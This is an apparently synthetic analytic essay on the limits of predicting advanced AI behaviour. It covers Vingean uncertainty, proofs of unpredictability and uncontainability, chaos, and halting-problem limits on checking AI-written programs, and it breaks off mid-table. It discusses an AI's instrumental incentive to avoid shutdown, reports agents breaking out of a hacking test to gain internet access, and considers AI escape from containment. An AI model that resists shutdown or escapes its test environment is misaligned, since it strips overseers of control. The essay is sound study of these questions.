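# Can the designers of advanced AI foresee what it will do?

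## What designers would need to foresee

The people who write a chess program usually cannot say which move it will play next, but they can say that it will try to win. This was true of IBM's engineers and Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, writes that the developers of IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and of the Go program AlphaZero also knew that their system would use whatever actions it had to win, but not which decision it would make at any given turn. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, write that to get a superhuman player, the programmers had to give up predicting its "local, specific game behavior".

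A chess program's surprises can do little harm because they are confined to the board. Developers now accept the same unpredictability in systems that write software, answer medical questions and operate computers for their users. They have to approve such a system before they know everything it will do. How much they can know beforehand depends a good deal on what they are trying to predict.

### Actions, results, dispositions, effects on society

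A system's actions are its outputs, such as a chess move, a sentence, or a command typed into a computer. Its result is what those actions bring about. Deep Blue's engineers could predict the result fairly well but could hardly predict the actions at all, which is called Vingean uncertainty. The reverse also happens. Someone who sets up a program to send the same letter to ten thousand addresses knows every action it will take, but may have no idea whether anybody will reply.

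A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across a whole class of situations, including situations that never come up. "It does not reveal passwords" describes a disposition. Much of what a designer wants to approve is a disposition, since nobody can list the situations in advance. Dispositions are hard to establish, because a test shows only what the system did in the cases tested. In a simple machine, the designer can see the disposition directly in how the machine works. The mathematician Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described game-playing machines that gave each feature of a position a fixed numerical weight and chose the play with the highest total. He wrote that such a machine had a rigid "chess personality" to a human opponent. Machines that revised their weights after reviewing past games seemed much less rigid, and a trick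 that had beaten one of them last week might fail this week.

Effects on society are even harder to foresee, because they depend on what other people do, including customers, competitors, thieves and legislators. Chess shows that a forecast of capability can be accurate without predicting these effects. Wiener's friends in the field expected a machine to play master chess within 10 to 25 years, and Belle, a machine from Bell Labs, earned an American master's title within that period, in 1983. But the forecast didn't cover how strong programs would change the game. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) proposed letting teams of one human and one computer into tournaments, and Kasparov played a match of that kind five years later. Players also began to cheat with programs hidden in their phones, which nobody could have foreseen just by reading a chess program's code.

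### Three kinds of failure

Wiener imagines a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt making bottles that nobody will buy before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Nobody in the story predicted this, but more thought beforehand would have prevented it, since anyone could easily have seen that the program had no term for demand.

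An outcome is unforeseeable if the designers could not have predicted it beforehand with any method available to them. Suppose a checkers program learns from games against the public. Its exact strategy a month from now depends on moves that people have not yet made, so the designers cannot predict it, even by studying the program's code. They can still ensure that the program plays legal moves and weighs only the factors they gave it, and they can limit the damage a bad strategy would do.

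Some bad outcomes happen even though somebody predicted them. In *Science* in 1960, Wiener warned that a military might train a machine on a war game, and that if the game's rules for victory differed from what the country really wanted, the machine could win on points while the country was destroyed. If a government built that machine tomorrow and this happened, the government would have lacked someone with the authority and motive to act on the warning, rather than research into the machine's behaviour.

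The distinction between unforeseen and unforeseeable is less clear than the definitions suggest, because prediction takes time. Wiener allowed that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but he denied that they could count on doing so faster than the machine runs, or within any given number of years. An accurate prediction doesn't help if it arrives after the machine has acted. The distinction is also hard to draw fairly after an accident, because the developer has a reason to claim that nobody could have known, and a critic who knows the outcome can easily believe that everybody should have. It seems fairer to ask what people had written down before the event, what methods available at the time would have found, and how much effort they would have taken.

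### Merton's causes of unanticipated consequences

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why deliberate action so often has effects that the actor did not expect. He was writing about people and institutions in general, and he warned against assuming that an unanticipated effect must be bad. The five causes he identified also apply fairly well to AI.

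Ignorance is the obvious reason people fail to foresee consequences. Merton did not think it always blameworthy, because gaining knowledge takes time and effort, and people have to act before they know everything. A company may release a chatbot without knowing how it handles questions in Welsh because nobody on the test team speaks Welsh. Error is a false belief about the consequences, often held because something worked before and the actor assumes it will work again. For example, the programmers of the checkers machines Wiener described had them use the same strategy throughout the game. It suited a crowded board but left the machines clumsy in the end game, where the problem is to manoeuvre into position.

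Merton's third cause is immediate interest, where someone wants the intended result so badly that they don't consider other results. A firm might, for example, cut the last two weeks of testing to launch before a rival. Vinge expected whole countries to face the same pressure. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Basic values can have a similar effect without greed. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, whose discipline of work and thrift produced wealth that then weakened the discipline. A programmer who believes on principle that software belongs to everyone may publish a powerful model and consider it irrelevant who downloads it.

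The last kind of prediction is the self-defeating one, in which a public forecast changes the behaviour it forecasts. Suppose people learn of a trap that always beats a certain learning checkers program. Everyone plays the trap, the program keeps losing to it, and the next revision of the weights removes the weakness. The prediction that the trap will work turns out false because people believed it. Safety researchers would often be glad of this, since publishing a warning about a flaw may lead someone to repair it. But it makes their record hard to score. If a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecast may have been wrong or the warning may have prevented the disaster, and the outcome alone doesn't show which.

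### Why developers cannot read a trained model's behaviour off its code

In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules the program follows. When a cash machine refuses a withdrawal for lack of funds, a line of code has compared the amount requested with the balance, and a patient reader can find that line.

The checkers machines of 1960 had already moved a step away from this. A simplified version of their scoring rule looks like this:

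score of a move = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (mobility) + w₃ × (command of the board) + …

The programmer chose the factors, and the machine set the weights w₁, w₂, w₃ by checking which values best separated won games from lost ones. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, such machines were markedly better than the person who had programmed them. The programmer could still have printed out the weights and seen, for example, that mobility now counted for more than before, because each weight corresponded to a named factor.

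Modern language models, the systems behind chatbots, do without the names. Developers write a program that defines a network, which is a very long sequence of arithmetic operations containing billions of adjustable weights, and they start those weights at random values. They feed in a stretch of text. The network computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word), and the training program compares those probabilities with the word that really came next and expresses the miss as a single number, the loss L. For every weight w it then works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and it moves the weight a small step in the helpful direction:

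w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step over a very large body of text. In later rounds, people or other programs rate the model's answers, and similar arithmetic adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely.

Developers write the shape of the network, select the data and decide how to score the output. None of this includes an instruction for what to do when a user asks for help forging a prescription. The model's response comes from billions of numbers, called weights, acting together, and generally no single weight is responsible for it. Two models can run on identical code and behave quite differently because their developers trained them on different text. Researchers can find some meaningful structure inside networks, but they cannot yet use a model's weights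 to work out everything it will do.

A second difficulty would remain even if the weights were easier to read. Many different settings of the weights may perform equally well on the training examples but behave differently on an unfamiliar one. The loss measures performance only on the training examples, so developers cannot use it to tell such settings apart. They mostly learn how a model generalises, meaning how it behaves in situations unlike those of its training, by running it and watching. Wiener described the outline of this problem in far simpler machines, writing that automatic techniques take away from the designer "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

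### Agents, goals and superintelligence

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some result. A chess program is an agent in a limited sense, because it compares possible moves and plays the one it calculates is most likely to lead to a win. Saying that it "tries" or "wants" to win is shorthand for this process and doesn't imply that it has feelings. Its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, is to win. Taking the opponent's queen is an instrumental goal, which it pursues because doing so usually helps it win. The program will give up its own queen if that leads to checkmate.

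A superintelligence is a system that outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these fields, and excludes Deep Blue, which was good only at chess. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better ones.

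### Wiener, Good and Vinge

Wiener argued, against what he said the man in the street believes, that machines can produce things their makers did not put into them, so makers cannot assume they will always be able to step in and change a machine's course. He used the checkers players as his example. To stop a machine, people need the power to stop it and must know in time that it needs stopping. Where a machine acts too quickly or too irrevocably for them to know this in time, Wiener warned, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the purpose they really have. By the same reasoning, designers need less foresight if they can watch a system at their own pace and undo what it does. Much of the disagreement about how much designers must know in advance is about whether they will be able to do this.

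The idea that machines might improve machines dates back to at least the 1950s. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and, at some stage, to take control. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician Good (1959) wrote that there would be an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one, and thought it would be important to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good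 concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first steps of the argument follow from the definition, but the word "unquestionably" needs more support. A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, after a long time, and find the next improvement harder still. Models of self-improvement depend on how large each improvement is, how long it takes, and how much harder the next one becomes. A passage in Good's abstract may be more relevant to designers' foresight. He expected his own theory of the brain to explain part of the first such machine's behaviour. Later machines would be designed by other machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they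 will devise?"

Vinge made the strongest claim of the three. He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded", and he thought the triggering event might surprise even the researchers who caused it. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, he argued, while humans can test possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that do this even faster would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. He said science-fiction writers had been the first to feel the singularity, as "an opaque wall across the future". He admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen in the month or two after the event.

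He did not claim total ignorance himself. In the same essay he names human extinction as one possibility and expects roughly human-level automation to have a use in the world afterwards. He also holds that people are free to set the initial conditions, though they may not know which choice is right. Yampolskiy collects replies that challenge the claim of total ignorance. The physicist Michael Nielsen answered that the laws of physics would still exclude some futures. Bostrom went further and argued that if people build the superintelligence, they can influence what it values, and if its technology is powerful enough to make the world fit those values, anyone who knows the values can predict roughly what the world will look like. In the terms used above, Bostrom predicts the result from the final goal without predicting the actions. This looks right as far as it goes, but it relies heavily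 on the assumption that the builders can influence what the system values. A developer who trains a model cannot write its values into the code, and has to infer from its behaviour what the training produced.

Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by the end of the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

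## Predicting a smarter system's actions and predicting its results

Vinge first ran into the problem of prediction while writing fiction, and later wrote about it as a mathematician. He had an idea for a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. An author can say a character is brilliant and describe what the character achieves, but can't write out the character's plans without thinking of them first.

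Vingean uncertainty, named after Vernor Vinge, means being unsure of a more capable agent's actions but fairly sure of their result. A chess example shows how someone can hold both beliefs at once, even though the actions produce the result.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game. Suppose a casual player watches Deep Blue open and, having no idea how it chooses, gives each move a probability of 5 per cent. Assume for simplicity that every later position also offers 20 moves and that he gives each of those 5 per cent too. Over 1,000 positions he makes 20,000 forecasts, and exactly 1,000 come true. His forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that the things he calls 5 per cent likely happen 5 per cent of the time, but they are not very informative.

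RandomBlue is a second player that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities in the observer's forecast for Deep Blue. Here, that gives each of twenty moves a 5 per cent chance. The observer therefore makes the same forecast for either player's next move, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

Suppose one of the 20 possible moves in a chess position wins and the other 19 lose. The observer can't see which move wins, but he trusts Deep Blue to find it.

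| | Chance of any particular move | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 1/20 | 1 |
| RandomBlue | 1/20 | 1/20 |

If a game contains three such positions, RandomBlue gets through all of them once in 8,000 games. Deep Blue's move depends on which move wins, while RandomBlue's depends on the die, so the observer should react differently to a surprising move from each. If Deep Blue gives up its queen for no visible reason, he has probably missed something, but if RandomBlue does it, he should take the queen.

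A reasoner who could compute every consequence of its beliefs could not be in this state of mind. The rules of chess determine which of the 20 moves wins, so finding it takes only calculation. An observer with unlimited computing power would find the winning move and assign a probability of 100 per cent to Deep Blue playing it. RandomBlue, which picks its moves using the observer's forecast, would also play that move every time, so the two players would be equally strong.

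The conflict also appears in the probabilities of whole games. The probability of a game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it. If the observer's forecasts for the two players agree in every position, they imply the same probability for every possible game. They therefore also imply the same chance of winning, which is the sum of the probabilities of the winning games. He would notice that his beliefs conflict if he calculated all these probabilities, but he never will, because 40 moves by each side with 20 options at every turn make 20⁸⁰ possible games, or about 10¹⁰⁴.

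### Yampolskiy's proof

The general rule is called Vinge's Principle. According to the entry *Vinge's Principle* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in a domain too complicated for perfect play. If you knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making the same moves, so its programmers had to give up predicting them, at least without a machine to help. Likewise, anyone who approves the design of a more capable system, including an AI that designs its own successor, has to decide without knowing exactly what the new system will observe, compute or do.

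Yampolskiy turned this idea into a proof by contradiction, which runs as follows:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Anyone who can predict those decisions can make the same ones.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.

The first three steps imply that a person is as smart as the superintelligence. The fourth rules this out, so the supposition in step 1 must be false. The argument is valid, but how much it establishes depends on what counts as predicting and on whether steps 2 and 3 are true.

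Yampolskiy's proof concerns predicting every decision a smarter system makes. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such proofs, lists his paper under its published title, which limits the claim to "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent". Somebody could predict most of the actions without contradicting the proof. For example, a beginner can predict a grandmaster's next move when the grandmaster is in check and has only one legal move. But if the beginner predicts 39 moves out of 40, the one they miss is likely to be one they would never have found themselves, and it may decide the game.

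Step 2 fails when the predictor relies on something other than their own skill. A passenger who reads the route off a satnav can predict every turn without being able to plan the route. Similarly, a developer could predict a system's actions by asking it to print its plan before acting, provided that it prints its real plan and nothing forces it to change that plan.

A more general method is to run a copy of the system, which produces the same output if it has the same program, inputs and random numbers. A reader of the Arbital entry objects that a person could in principle do this for Deep Blue by working through all its computations on paper. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, so someone who managed one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play. The reader concludes that if such machines count as more intelligent at all,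 the principle holds for them only under a time limit. In other words, the proof is about people working unaided in the time available. This seems right, and it matters in practice because developers have machines to help them and can run a copy before connecting the system to anything. But they learn only how the copy responds to the inputs they feed it, not what the system will do with a message that a customer will write next year, and computability theory limits how much anyone can learn about programs in general without running them.

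Exact prediction is in one respect even harder than the proof assumes. To predict all of Kasparov's moves, you would have to predict his mistakes too, which would require a theory of his mind as well as mastery of chess.

Yampolskiy allows that people may make statistical predictions that are better than chance. Suppose a developer knows from 100,000 trial runs that a coding assistant deletes a file it should have kept about once in 10,000 tasks. That is enough for her to decide how often to make backups, but not enough if a single deletion would be a disaster, because she can't say which tasks will cause one.

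Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how far an observation shifts the observer's beliefs. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. The chess example is evidence against this rule, at least for single moves. Suppose the observer starts at 50–50 on whether he is facing Deep Blue or RandomBlue. Any move had a 5 per cent chance under either hypothesis, so seeing it leaves him at 50–50, and his Bayesian surprise is zero. He learns about his opponent's intelligence only from the result. If the opponent wins from the position with one winning move, the odds go to 20 to 1 in favour of Deep Blue, a probability of about 95 per cent.

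Closed domains are an exception to the proof. People already know how to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine can play it better, and a person can work out which moves a perfect player might make. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that one can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and calls such a program fully controllable, explainable and safe. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds the caveat that a machine would have options outside the grid if it could use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch the human player in the face. Nobody worries about a tic-tac-toe program doing this, but any computer that runs a closed game is part of the open world.

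With these qualifications, the proof shows that an unaided person can't predict, in the time available, every decision of a superintelligence in a domain where people don't already know the best move. This is true, and it nearly restates the definition of superintelligence. Yampolskiy concludes from it that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, but this conclusion also needs the premise that safety requires predicting each action. Lift engineers can make sure that the doors stay shut between floors without knowing which floors the passengers will choose. The proof doesn't show that a comparable guarantee is impossible for a superintelligence, though it may well be.

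### Cognitive uncontainability

Sometimes people can't even list the things a system might do. In a 2015 Arbital entry, Yudkowsky calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" in a domain when we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds and can't predict precisely what it can and can't do. His example is a strong chess program playing a novice. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but he can imagine everything it might do in the wider world, because he knows it won't reach out and knock the board over.

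An AI can be uncontainable even if it is worse than people at the task overall, because it may search among strategies that people rarely consider and find one that nobody expected. Arbital explains most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour this way. So developers can't assume that a system is predictable just because it is less capable than they are.

In weak uncontainability, people fail to think of a strategy but could see that it would work if shown it. In strong uncontainability, they couldn't see this even when shown, because the strategy relies on facts they don't know. The entry *strong uncontainability* illustrates this with the example of someone in the 10th century guessing how a person of the 20th would cool a house. They might suggest building it somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room, but they would not suggest an air conditioner. Even with an exact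 blueprint, they would have no reason to think it would cool anything until somebody explained how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity drives a compressor.

The difference matters for designers who plan to review what a system proposes before it acts. Under weak uncontainability, the review can work because the reviewers only have to judge a plan, not invent it. Under strong uncontainability, they may approve a harmful plan because they can't see how it does harm, or reject an excellent one because it looks pointless.

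One argument for expecting strong uncontainability is that some domains are rich and poorly understood. Human psychology is the standard example, because it is very complicated and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it. The other argument is that people in the 10th century had the same brains as people in the 20th but could not have anticipated the 20th century, so it would be a strange coincidence if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter.

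However, people know some domains very well. Chemists have tested the rules of chemical reactions so thoroughly that even an extremely intelligent agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. We also see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. This absence is weak evidence against some of the most extreme abilities, such as faster-than-light travel. If such travel were possible, the lack of visitors would be even harder to explain.

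These arguments mostly concern different domains, so they can all be right. For example, a superintelligence might be strongly uncontainable in persuasion but fairly easy to bound in chemistry. The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because people of the 10th century lacked knowledge, not intelligence, and a patient teacher could have explained the air conditioner to them. No teacher could explain it to a chimpanzee. The entry leaves open which comparison fits humans and a superintelligence. It also leaves open how confident anyone could be, under the best conditions, of having contained an AI in a sealed computer with very limited outputs, and whether the figure is nearer 20 or 80 per cent.

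### What Bostrom and Nielsen thought was still predictable

Several writers replied in 1998 to Vinge's claim that people could know nothing beyond the singularity. Bostrom noted that this was a strong claim, since it ruled out learning about that future by any means. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they couldn't connect anything they did now with what happened later.

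Bostrom also made specific predictions, which Yampolskiy quotes. He expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, he expected economic rationality to explain some of their behaviour. He thought each plausible set of values would define an "attractor", the state of the world containing as much as possible of whatever is valued, and that the future would probably settle into one of a fairly small number of these states. He admitted that it might be hard to work out what the state would look like even if we knew the values. We could know that a system's goal is to maximise pleasure, for instance, without knowing which physical structure contains the most of it.

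Nielsen took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and answered that a useful prediction doesn't have to be certain. It only has to give different futures different probabilities, as when people thought before the 1996 American presidential election that Clinton was much more likely to win than Dole. He also pointed out that physics can yield new limits without new experiments. In 1982, physicists proved from principles known since the 1920s that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. We therefore know that a superintelligence couldn't build such a device, even if we know nothing about how it thinks.

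In his reply, Vinge more modestly wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is much easier to defend than the claim that the future lies behind an opaque wall. In *Singularity*, a message to a discussion list, Hanson complained that the concept now seemed to amount to "big changes will come when we get superhumans". I think both sides gained from the exchange. Nielsen's exclusions hold whatever the system's goals are, but they are very broad, and many terrible futures are compatible with the laws of physics. Bostrom's predictions are much more specific, but nearly all of them depend on knowing the system's goals or assuming that they include expansion.

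### What someone must know to predict a result

In the 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident enough of reaching the airport to get into the car. He doesn't need to know where in the city they started, but he must believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city.

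If any of these beliefs is false, the prediction fails. A friend who secretly wants him to stay another day may drive competently to the wrong place, and one who means well but moved to the city yesterday may get lost. Deep Blue's engineers knew exactly what its goal was, but they couldn't have been certain in 1997 that it would beat Kasparov, since it had lost a match to him the year before.

Predicting a system's results without predicting its actions is ordinary. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on, because the thermostat switches the heating on and off to keep the room at that temperature. They also have to trust that the boiler is powerful enough to heat the room.

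This method predicts only what the goal covers. The passenger can predict from his friend's wish to get him to the airport that he will arrive, but not whether the friend will run red lights on the way. Similarly, Deep Blue's designers can predict that it will win, but not how many pieces will be left on the board. If they had cared about that, they would have had to put it into the goal or check it some other way. Yampolskiy makes the related point that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. As a system gets more capable, its designers can be more confident that it will reach its goal, but they may know less about what else will happen along the way.

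Predicting a smarter system's results also requires its designers to know its goal, as Deep Blue's designers did. Developers who have to infer a trained model's goal from its behaviour may get it wrong.

### Instrumental convergence

We may be able to predict something about a capable agent without knowing its final goal. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital about finding a giant alien machine. We might not know what the machine was for, but if we saw superconducting cables in it, we could guess that its makers wanted to move electricity efficiently, because that is useful for many purposes.

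Instrumental convergence is the thesis that sufficiently capable agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. Bostrom's list includes preserving themselves, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology, and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

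To use the thesis for prediction, someone needs roughly these premises:

1. The system is an agent, which chooses actions by how well they serve its final goal.
2. For most final goals, staying in operation and having more resources make success more likely.
3. The system can see this, and it has an opportunity to act on it.
4. Nothing else it cares about, and no cost or risk, outweighs the benefit.

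The second premise supports less than people often infer from it. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left, where the only outcome is being switched off, or right, where it can choose any of three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it will go right three times out of four. This is a real tendency to stay switched on, but one agent in four still goes left, and the figure depends entirely on the assumption that all four favourites are equally likely. If training made being switched off on request the favourite of nine agents out of ten, nine out of ten would go left.

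According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Gallow argues that randomly selected desires bias an agent towards certain choices but don't guarantee that it will make them. *The Veto Variable* defends an incentive of this kind without relying on random goals, but concedes that knowing an incentive's direction without knowing its size does not amount to a prediction. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis, including mathematical theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. He argues that none of them establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI systems will seek power and thereby threaten humanity's existence.

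Options also often can't be ranked by power. Suppose an agent can have either a million pounds or the passwords to a laboratory's computers. Which gives it more power depends on what it wants to do, so the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't predict which it will take. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) grants that this is true in many situations. But it argues that the thesis predicts more when an agent could get absolute or nearly absolute power, presumably because such an agent could achieve almost anything it wanted. If this is right, the thesis is more useful for forecasting what a system will do in the most dangerous situations than in ordinary ones.

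Some recent behaviour fits the thesis. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills. Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of an independent investigation, said afterwards that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful, without a specific idea of how it would help them. Premise 2 would lead one to expect this kind of behaviour. But this is only one incident, the tasks turned out to be impossible to solve legitimately, and OpenAI could not have used the thesis to predict that it would happen in that particular test. I think instrumental convergence is a good reason to check for certain behaviours and to make them difficult. Yampolskiy's statement that all sufficiently intelligent agents "will converge" on these goals is much stronger than the arguments justify.

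### Chaos limits the AI's own foresight

Some things are unpredictable even for a system that knows more than the people trying to predict it, however intelligent it is. AI Impacts, a research group, worked out an example with a simplified pinball table. The table has three round disks in a triangle, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the others. It has no friction or slope, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

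Imagine two balls on parallel paths separated by a tiny distance Δb, which stands for the uncertainty about where the ball really is. They hit a disk at slightly different places on its curved surface, where the angle of the surface differs by Δθ. Geometry gives

Δb = R cos θ × Δθ

Because a ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, the two paths leave the disk at an angle of 2Δθ to each other. They then travel at least a distance L before the next collision, so the new gap between them is at least

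2L × Δθ = (2L/R) × Δb / cos θ

Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 2L/R, which is 5 with these measurements. After N bounces, the uncertainty is at least 5ᴺ times its initial value.

If the player knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces the uncertainty is 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can't predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Knowing the starting position much more precisely wouldn't help, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means the velocity would be less certain, and the forecast would still fail after a similar number of bounces.

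Better measurement extends the prediction surprisingly little. Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can no longer predict its path after four bounces. Atomic precision, which is a million times finer, adds only eight more bounces. The rules of motion are simple and completely known, so a cleverer player has nothing further to work out. Past the twelfth bounce, the uncertainty is irreducible, even for a superintelligence.

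Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use weather as a larger example. Simulations predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than the historical averages for the place and season. A superintelligence might extend that limit somewhat, but each extra day would require many times more precision than the last.

Intelligence can still be useful in a chaotic world. Professional pinball players are much better than beginners. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the table. The calculation also assumes that nobody touches the ball once it's moving. A player who could nudge it after every second bounce wouldn't need to predict its path twelve bounces ahead, just as a driver doesn't need to foresee every gust of wind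 to stay on the road.

Chaos does not rule out statistical forecasts either. Heninger and Johnson explain that in relatively simple chaotic systems, one can often reliably predict how frequently different things will happen. In others, the frequencies change unpredictably, so even statistical forecasts fail, though some patterns may remain.

It is much harder to show that chaos limits foresight in the cases people care about most. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically under some conditions but not others. Researchers don't know whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic uncertainty into differences in behaviour. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over a long time. I would not rely on this for safety,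 since a manipulator can watch how someone responds and adjust. This unpredictability would also limit the designers, who could not foresee exactly what people will ask of their system and so could not foresee exactly what it will do in reply.

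## What computability theory rules out

Anyone who has a program's code and input has complete information about what it will do, unlike a pinball player, who can't measure the ball's position finely enough to predict its path. But computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can work out, shows that even complete information isn't always enough to answer a simple question about a program. Because AI systems are programs, several writers have concluded from this that nobody can guarantee their safety.

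### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 will clearly stop, but other cases are much harder to judge. Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is easy to understand, but nobody knows whether it will ever open the safe. The conjecture has no exceptions below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test that people could practically run.

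The halting problem asks for one method that can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Suppose somebody has written a checker that always finishes and always gives the right answer. Then a programmer could use it to write a program D, which works as follows:

1. D takes the text of some program as its input.
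2. D runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If the checker answers "it stops", D goes into an endless loop. If the checker answers "it runs forever", D stops.

Given its own text as input, D runs forever if the checker outputs "stops" and stops if the checker outputs "runs forever". The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

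We can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. If it is still running after a year, we can't conclude from this that it will run forever, because it might stop the next day.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Rice's theorem shows that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether the code is longer than a page.

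### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to dangerous AI. Their proof turns any question about halting into a question about harm:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anything, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T stops.
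4. A checker that was always right about harm would therefore reveal whether T stops on I.
5. No checker can do this for every T and I, so no checker is always right about harm.

Nobody has to run the harmful program, because the argument only needs someone to be able to write it.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate any program on any input, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms people. They conclude that containing it is impossible, where containment means stopping the machine when it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. Locking the machine in a vault forever would prevent harm but would not count as containment, because it would also prevent harmless actions. The theorem rules out only a perfect way of sorting harmful actions from harmless ones.

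"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" also infers from Rice's theorem that we may not know when superintelligence has arrived, since no method can recognise it in every program. This is much less worrying than it sounds, because we can still test a particular program. People found out that Deep Blue was good at chess by playing against it, without a method for measuring the strength of every possible chess program.

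### Checking the programs that an AI writes

The theorem is most relevant where a checker really does have to deal with arbitrary programs. Pérez-Acle considers an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs, and needs evidence for each verdict that a machine can check in finite time. He proves that the two rulebooks can't both be complete for any of three ordinary rules:

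| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets you hold | No | No |
| Answer every customer eventually | No | No |

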